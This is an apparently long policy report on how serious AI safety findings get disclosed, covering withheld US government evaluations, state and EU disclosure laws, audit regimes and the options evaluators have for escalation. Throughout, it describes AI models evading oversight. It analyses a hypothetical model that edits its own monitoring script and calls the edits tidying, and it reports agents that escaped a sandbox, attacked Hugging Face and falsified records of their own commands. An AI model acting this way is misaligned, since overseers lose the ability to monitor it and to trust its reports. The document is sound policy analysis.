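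The UK AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. Its 2026 warning about monitoring, for example, was unwelcome news for the whole industry and drew on tests of models the public could not yet examine. But the public can't tell from a published warning how many other findings the institute has kept private, and the institute relies on developers to give it models to test.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that members of Congress began asking in August why its safety reports had suddenly stopped. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The AI agents that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation would have taken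 up 4% of CAISSI's budget.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it on an acting basis.

According to the Associated Press, two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, had described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination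 problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

This could make the centre more effective. If its testers found that an unreleased model could help someone attack the power grid, they could tell senior officials the same day. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press also thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money.

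Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and publication may have ended for another reason. But the White House has a stake in the findings. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and a grave finding about a leading American model would hinder that goal. An informal arrangement makes the problem worse because outsiders can't look up who is allowed to change a report or stop its release.

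The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, analyses the results and shares them with the public. Car buyers can use those results, but customers choosing an AI model can no longer see what CAISI found.

A government might also prefer secrecy if a model is very good at finding unknown flaws in software, because an intelligence agency might want to use those flaws before anyone repairs them. A public warning would undermine that. Sending the finding to an agency that defends computer networks, as well as to one that attacks them, would reduce the risk that it is kept secret for this reason.

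### The framework the White House will not release

CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised this voluntary framework in August but not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release.

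The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the records in August and then sued for them. In September it narrowed its request to the AI testing framework, the documents naming the government's "trusted partners", the legal authority for the arrangements, and the terms on which AI companies take part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused to produce key documents despite an agreement it reached with the group that month.

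Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release any part of them separately. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. To withhold it, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications.

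Some of this secrecy may be justified, since describing how the government tests for hacking ability could help a developer prepare a model to pass. There seems to be much less danger in publishing who receives the results, how long the government keeps them confidential, and whether CAISSI may warn the public. Without those terms, readers can't tell whether CAISSI's silence about a model means it found nothing, found something and told only the developer, or never tested the model.

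Developers have made few promises to tell governments about serious findings on their own initiative. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, examined their commitments as of late 2025. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protections above the company's second level. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to" share information with authorities about a model that posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Some laws now require reports to regulators, but voluntary promises still matter for findings those laws do not cover.

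### Other developers

Rival developers understand these findings better than almost anyone, and they may have the same problem. A trick that gets past one company's chemical-weapons filter, for example, may get past the others too. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, have signed an information-sharing agreement. These firms include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers vulnerabilities that could compromise safety or security, threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

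The earlier examples of the filter flaw and the model that helps people plan a dangerous virus fit this list well. The model that edits its own monitoring script fits less clearly, because the agreement focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A misaligned model inside one company might not seem to qualify until it had carried out an attack, but other developers would badly want to know if a common training method had produced it.

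The institute found it unclear how companies implement and use the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether any led to a fix. The institute also found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with other companies.

Competitors cannot order one another to fix anything. They might privately press a careless company to act, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all, but the same worry gives them all a reason to keep bad news quiet. A rival can also learn from a warning about a dangerous ability what is now possible, and be encouraged to catch up. The agreement is therefore most useful for flaws that several companies can repair, and is a poor substitute for telling someone outside the industry.

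### Matching information to recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to these recipients and to independent experts, with different types of information going to different groups.

| Type of information | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, computing power, upcoming training runs, planned uses | Governments only |
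| Risks and harms | Internal and external test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, alignment methods, security procedures and their failures | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |

The division is meant to protect trade secrets. An incident report would describe what the model did without revealing its design or training data to competitors. Developers could also limit who sees a finding within a government, so that a biosecurity agency received details of a biological danger that other departments didn't need.

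Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. This rule gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. But a company that stays out might never hear about a flaw in its own model, and its customers would bear the risk. For urgent flaws, warning every affected developer would be safer, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks.

Kolt and colleagues suggest removing a developer's name from damaging reports before sharing them with competitors and experts, but giving governments the full version. They accept that readers may still guess the name from the tests described. This would probably happen often, because there are so few leading developers. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that companies pay a deposit before joining the scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

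The experts would come from universities and civil society. They would need strong information security, knowledge that the government lacks, and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. They would read the reports and advise governments on what to ask developers. A panel like this could notice that a company had stopped reporting one kind of test, which a busy official might miss.

But the experts would sometimes lack the evidence they needed. In the case of the model that edits its monitoring script, they would get the test results and a description of the monitors. The training objectives, including what the developer rewarded the model for, may explain the behaviour, but they are reserved for governments. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and give no precise rule for separating them. An exception letting the experts see training records that bear directly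 on a serious finding would help.

The scheme also relies on developers to report the findings, including those of outside evaluators. A developer could omit or understate an awkward result. Kolt and colleagues recommend legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and using auditors to help detect it. A simpler safeguard would be to let evaluators send their own findings to the same recipients.

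### Which parts exist today?

Some governments have bodies that can receive findings withheld from the public, but the American one, CAISI, falls short of what Kolt and colleagues wanted. They said such a body needs information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. They named CAISI's predecessor as a key recipient in the United States. CAISI's past tests show some technical competence, but its resources and independence are limited.

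The Frontier Model Forum's agreement provides part of the exchange between developers. Its public description doesn't show whether a company has to contribute to receive warnings, or whether members can report anonymously.

The expert panel is the least developed part. METR came close to filling this role with its Frontier Risk Report on four companies, but evaluators work under contracts with the companies, which decide what to show them. The kind of panel Kolt and colleagues describe would routinely receive reports from every participating developer and advise governments on them.

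Adding recipients makes it less likely that everyone ignores a finding, but more likely that someone leaks it. Suppose each recipient independently ignores half of the serious findings it receives and has a 2% chance of leaking the dangerous details of each one.

| Number of recipients | Chance that all ignore the finding | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |

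Most of the benefit comes from the first few recipients, provided they are independent of one another. CAISSI and the White House office that directs it would count as one recipient, as would a company board and a board committee with mostly the same members.

The Safety and Security Committee is the only recipient outside OpenAI's management that Transluce has named for a grave finding in one of the company's internal-only models. The committee should hear first because it can act fastest. A government body and a few independent experts should also receive the finding, because they would have had no part in approving the model's use and could ask what the committee had done about the finding.

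## What does the law require to be disclosed, and by whom?

OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's findings because OpenAI agreed to it, but a law can require disclosure even from a developer that would never agree. The European Union and three American states now have such laws for the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed a national one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois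 Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the Illinois law's requirement for an annual independent audit, which California and New York do not have.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Proposed |
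| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | As California | As California | As California, with extra duties for the largest |
| What triggers an incident report | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | As California | As California | As California, but loss of control or stolen weights count without injury |
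| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| Who receives it | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| What becomes public | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed | Framework; a report on each released model | As California | As California, plus the redacted audit report | As Illinois, plus redacted reports by licensed verifiers |
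| Permitted redactions | Commercial secrets; details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | As California | As California | As California, plus risk-prevention mechanisms |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | $1 million per violation per day |

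A framework here is a developer's written procedures for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. In the three states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish one. Smaller developers of powerful models must still report incidents, but only developers above that threshold face the fines in the table.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and the European maximum is roughly 3%. The federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that withheld an incident report for a month could owe $30 million.

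### What counts as an incident?

The three states all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

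Developers must report a "critical safety incident". This covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by a loss of control or by access to or theft of a model's weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Only this last kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

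Most serious safety findings, as this report uses the term, are therefore not reportable incidents. The model that helps people plan a dangerous virus and the leaky chemical-weapons filter both pose catastrophic risks, but neither is an incident until someone exploits it to cause harm. The model that edits its own monitoring script probably counts as an incident, provided the developer accepts that the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first and can decide it has nothing to report.

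The attack on Hugging Face tested the definition within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to disclose the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because the exclusion applies to a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. METR also found that some of the agents had falsified records of their own commands.

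A regulator could call that deception and cite the attack as evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, which falls far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

An earlier version of New York's bill would have avoided some of this argument. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including events that had not yet hurt anyone. The amended law uses California's narrower definition. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to cover monitoring during training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

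### What do the states let the public see?

All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws. Each state will instead send its legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials may leave out the most useful details, since these could identify the developer.

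The public learns more from what developers must publish themselves. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can satisfy this requirement. None of the three laws requires the developer to print the evaluator's conclusion, so it could name the evaluator, say how long the evaluator worked and summarise the results in its own words.

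A model that the developer never releases needs no such report. Instead, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state's office must agree to any change. Officials could learn from these summaries about models like the internal-only one that Transluce will examine but may not write about in public. That depends on the developer assessing the risk and summarising the assessment fairly.

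All three states' reporting systems also accept incident reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's. An evaluator would also have to consider its confidentiality agreement before filing, and the whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws protect the developer's own risk staff rather than an evaluator's.

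These laws still give outsiders grounds for complaint, because a large developer must follow its published framework and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated this coding model a high cybersecurity risk. Under SB 53, breaking such commitments can be illegal, though only California's Attorney General can take a violation to court.

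The ban on misleading statements might also apply to claims about the failing chemical-weapons filter. A developer that claims the filter stops nearly every request, after an evaluator has shown otherwise, would struggle to use the law's defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The law less clearly requires the developer to correct a claim it made before it knew about the failure.

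### How do Europe's rules differ?

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start imposing fines a year later.

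The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signing the code is voluntary, and most leading developers have accepted at least this chapter, though Meta refused to sign. Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

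The five-day category does not require an injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face seems to fit it. It is less certain whether the rules cover a prototype that a developer never puts on the European market.

Signatories also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are so scarce, but it could also excuse a developer whose terms no good evaluator would accept.

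The code covers evaluators' own reports more fully than the American state laws do. A developer has to include or link to any available evaluator reports in the report it sends the AI Office, in a way that leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The code also preserves existing confidentiality obligations, which keeps this from being a strong protection, because an evaluator that has signed away its right to publish does not get it back. The public is entitled only to summaries of the developer's framework and model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

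### What may an Illinois auditor disclose?

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. It is the first American law to require an outside auditor's report.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, the reports on released models, the summaries about internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer could write a weak framework, follow it and pass. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check directly whether the developer reported them all. The auditor could still notice an omission, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

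The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although it may not make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this work, but OpenAI could, because the rule doesn't cover stakes held by competitors. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule excludes a consultancy that sells the developer's models to its own clients.

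The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality. These terms are supposed to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. A term meant only to spare the developer embarrassment would go beyond that purpose, but the Act provides no procedure for an auditor to challenge it.

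The auditor must then write and sign a report that states whether the developer substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the staff involved and their conflicts of interest, the methods used, and the kind of information reviewed. METR already discloses several of these things voluntarily.

From that point the developer controls the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If they ask for access, the developer must show them the report, but only with redactions. The public records exemption mentions unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some, but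 the audit provisions don't require developers to provide them.

The auditor has no duty to warn the state or the public, and the Act gives it no right to publish. If the auditor thinks a redaction hides something serious, it may have to keep quiet. METR's agreement with Anthropic, however, allows METR to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified.

The Illinois law limits what a developer can hide. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction. A statement that the developer did not comply contains no trade secret, so a developer that removed it would risk a fine. The public will therefore probably learn the auditor's verdict, but may not see enough of the evidence to judge it.

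### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees that same day. Unless Congress passes the bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though a member could reintroduce it in the next one.

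The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. It would add a stronger check for developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess it continuously.

This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This job is more useful than a compliance check but much harder, because two competent verifiers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how many medical discoveries would justify a small chance of a pandemic.

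The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any limits on the verifier's access. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether those plans are adequate.

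The verifier would have to report urgent findings sooner. If new information showed that an earlier reassuring conclusion no longer held, it would have to tell both parties within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This is the only one of these American measures that would require an outsider to report such a risk to someone who can stop the developer.

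The bill would also put a verifier's licence at risk if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, but not if the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had much less to gain from honesty. Developers would still choose their verifier, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors.

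The developer would have to publish a redacted version of each regular report within 30 days. Federal or participating state law officers could challenge a redaction they considered excessive. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether it was allowed, and could read the original if necessary. None of the three state laws sets out a comparable review.

But the bill requires publication only of the regular reports, not of the seven-day warnings, the 72-hour referrals or the verifier's opinion on the developer's planned fixes. The public might read in March that a developer's safeguards were adequate and not see a warning in April that they no longer were.

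Passing the bill would also have a drawback. It would stop states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents a single national standard as an advantage for developers. A national standard would probably improve incident reporting too, because the federal definition includes any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt.

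However, much would depend on one federal office, led by someone the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The current administration has refused to release its own framework for testing AI models. Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers, so officials outside that administration would have the information and could act on it.

### What happened when companies had to publish audits?

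Two laws outside AI safety already require companies to publish audits of themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company publishes the report, and may remove confidential information and details that would create security risks or harm users. Unlike an Illinois developer, it must send the complete version to the authorities and explain what it removed.

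The first reports appeared in late 2024. Many platforms published reports that gave them a negative overall opinion, partly because failing a single duty is enough for one. This suggests that an unfavourable verdict can come out even when the developer controls publication, provided that the law fixes the form of the verdict and regulators hold the original. But some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about several of the most disputed questions.

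New York City's Local Law 144 had a much worse result. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for notices telling applicants about the tools. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

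The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, have decided that its tool didn't count, or be ignoring the law.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because job applicants rarely know that software has assessed them.

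AI developers will find it harder to avoid an audit unnoticed. There are only a few of them, the revenue and computing thresholds are fairly clear, and Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so a missing audit report will be obvious. A missing incident report will be harder to spot because the developer decides whether deception by a model "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", much as a New York employer decides whether its software counts as a hiring tool. If California's first annual summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or none were reported.

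### Do these laws give auditors a public voice?

Suppose that in 2028 an Illinois auditor discovers that a model has been editing the script that monitors it. The auditor tells the developer. If the developer accepts that this is a critical safety incident, it has 72 hours to report the behaviour confidentially to the state. If the behaviour also breaches the developer's framework, the auditor describes it in the annual report, and a redacted account becomes public within 30 days of the developer receiving that report. If the developer disputes that the behaviour is a critical safety incident, the auditor has no duty to tell the state, and its confidentiality terms may prevent it from doing so.

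Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that made the same discovery could tell the government without the developer's permission, and would have to if it thought a catastrophe was imminent. It would still have no express right to tell the public.

These laws therefore mainly require the developer to disclose. The Digital Services Act and SB 315 do make an auditor's conclusions public, but the audited company redacts and publishes them. Illinois could improve its law considerably by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the Attorney General on the day the developer receives it. The developer could still redact trade secrets from the public copy, but it would know that an official could compare that copy with the full report.

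## What can an auditor do when the developer will not disclose?

Suppose outside evaluators discover, two weeks into a six-week project, that the unreleased model from the earlier example is editing its own monitoring script and describing the edits as tidying. In four weeks, the developer will start training its next model with code that this one has written. The evaluators think the model is hiding some of its actions. The developer's safety team thinks it has picked up a bad coding habit and sees no reason for delay. The contract bars the evaluators from publishing anything about internal-only models.

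An auditor can appeal inside the company, tell the public that something is missing, withdraw, go to a regulator, or publish the findings anyway. The later options are generally worse for the auditor and harder to undo, so an auditor would normally try them in that order, but four weeks leaves little time for each.

### Appealing inside the company

An appeal takes little effort and lets the evaluators keep their access. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, formal appeals cover disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions", which may not include a dispute over how serious a finding is. But Transluce can also take concerns directly to the board's safety committee. In the invented case, the evaluators would need to do this straight away, because a final report would arrive just as the training began.

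The evaluators would probably do better to ask for a specific precaution than to argue about severity. Even if the developer still believes the edits are a habit, it could lock the monitoring script and have people review the training code the model has written. The board could also ask another evaluator to read the same logs without hearing the first team's view. If the evaluators make these requests in writing, with a date, directors will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them.

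An appeal to the board is also the quickest way to stop the training, since the board can order a halt. However, the directors know the company's staff much better than they know the evaluators, so they may take the staff's word, and the staff may be right.

### Telling the public that something is missing

If the appeal fails, the evaluators could announce that they have an unresolved disagreement with the developer about a serious finding. Journalists and officials would then know to ask questions. The developer could reply that the disagreement was minor, and the evaluators could not release the evidence to contradict it. Transluce's terms let it report restrictions that affected its conclusions, but a stricter contract might forbid even the announcement as the disclosure of a result.

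The contract could require the evaluators to state every month whether they know of a serious finding that the developer has not acted on and that they are not allowed to publish. A routine statement would work better than a one-off because the developer would have agreed to it before anyone knew the answer. A change from "no" to "yes" would alert people without revealing anything about the model's design.

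### Withdrawing

Leaving would let the evaluators stop giving credibility to an arrangement they no longer trust. But they would also lose access to the logs, so they could not tell whether the edits continued, and their confidentiality agreement would normally still bind them. If they left without announcing it, as METR allowed companies to leave its Frontier Risk Report, the public might assume the project had ended as planned.

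When a financial auditor leaves a listed company, the company has to explain why. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, says that companies at the time had five business days to report the departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The company had to disclose any accounting disagreements and any warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The SEC received about 2,800 of these reports in the 2002 fiscal year, though most were presumably routine.

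A listed company also has to find another auditor, who can read about the quarrel before accepting the job. No American law yet requires an AI developer to have an outside evaluator, though Illinois will start to require annual audits of large developers in 2028. For now, withdrawing would probably hurt evaluators more than the developer.

### Going to a regulator

In California, the evaluators could report the edits to the Office of Emergency Services as a possible critical safety incident. Officials could then ask why the developer had not reported them, though they may choose not to review a report from outsiders.

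Since 2016, US federal law has protected individuals, including contractors, from trade-secret lawsuits if they disclose a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not clearly stop a developer from suing for breach of contract, and it may not cover reports about a model that is dangerous but legal. Confidentiality agreements often permit disclosures that the law requires, but no US state AI law requires an outside evaluator to warn anyone.

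Reporting to a regulator would probably damage the auditor's relationship with the developer, but it would give the evidence to someone who does not depend on the developer for access, and it would keep the details from competitors.

### Publishing in breach of the contract

If the evaluators published the finding anyway, the public would learn of it at once. But the developer could end the project, seek a court order to take the report down, and sue for damages that a small nonprofit could not pay. Other developers might then refuse to give these evaluators access, or become warier of all evaluators. If the evaluators had misread the logs, they could not undo any of this.

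Breaking the contract is therefore hard to justify unless there is strong evidence of grave harm, officials have failed to act, and publication would help prevent the harm. The invented case probably does not qualify yet, because the evaluators are unsure why the model made the edits, and the public cannot protect itself by avoiding a model it was never able to use. A confidential report to officials is much easier to defend. If the evaluators eventually published, they could describe what the model did without revealing how the developer built it.

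### How financial auditors escalate

American accountants have a fixed procedure for a similar problem, set out in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). It applies when an auditor of a listed company comes across signs of an illegal act.

The auditor must decide whether the company probably broke the law and how this could affect its accounts, including through fines and damages. It must then tell management as soon as practicable and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. These first duties apply even if the illegal act does not affect the accounts.

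The auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard opinion. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy in that time, it has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. So if the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should have the information by Wednesday. The auditor may resign, but must still send the report.

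Private parties cannot sue the auditor over findings or statements in the reports it makes to the SEC under this procedure, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to stay silent. It may still lose a client by reporting, but it can face a civil penalty if it wilfully fails to report.

The EU's rule, Article 12 of Regulation 537/2014, is simpler. It covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces the article, which requires auditors to promptly tell the authorities about anything that may lead to a material breach of the laws governing the company's activities, threaten the company's survival, or cause the auditor to refuse or qualify its opinion. The auditor does not have to wait for the board to fail to act. A good-faith disclosure does not breach any contractual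 or legal restriction on disclosure.

The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also requires a company's old auditor to give the new one access to whatever it sent the authorities under Article 12. A company therefore cannot hide a warning by replacing the auditor who gave it. AI contracts could easily copy this rule.

| | When the auditor must report | Deadline for the auditor | Protection |
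|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | The company has not remedied a material illegal act and its board has not notified the SEC | One business day after the board's deadline | No private lawsuits over the report |
| EU Article 12 | Possible material breach, threat to the company's survival, or refused or qualified opinion | Promptly | A good-faith report breaches no contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | No duty to warn officials | – | None for warning officials |
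| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours | Immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm |

### How often do auditors use these duties?

Auditors and companies rarely send the SEC a Section 10A report. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* puts the average at about five a year over 29 years. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) explains that the agency let the official approval for collecting the reports lapse in 2021 because fewer than ten reports a year do not legally count as a "collection of information".

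GAO counted 29 reports up to May 2003. The SEC had taken action against 8 of the companies and was still investigating 10. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003). The accountants' professional body explained the numbers to GAO more favourably, saying that companies usually fix the problem once the auditor raises it.

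The number of reports cannot settle this disagreement, because a nearly useless reporting duty can produce as many reports as a nearly perfect one. Suppose 100 companies have broken the law, and the cost of fixing the violation varies evenly from zero to the cost of being reported. If auditors report only 5% of unfixed cases, the 5 companies with the cheapest fixes will make them, and auditors will report about 5 of the other 95. If auditors report 95% of unfixed cases, 95 companies will fix their violations, and auditors will again report about 5.

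Other evidence suggests that the duty to report helps but auditors still miss or ignore a lot. The SEC says the duty gives auditors more leverage over managers, and that companies are unlikely to publicly contradict the confidential reports. But by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. Six had been settled, five of them with suspensions of one to ten years.

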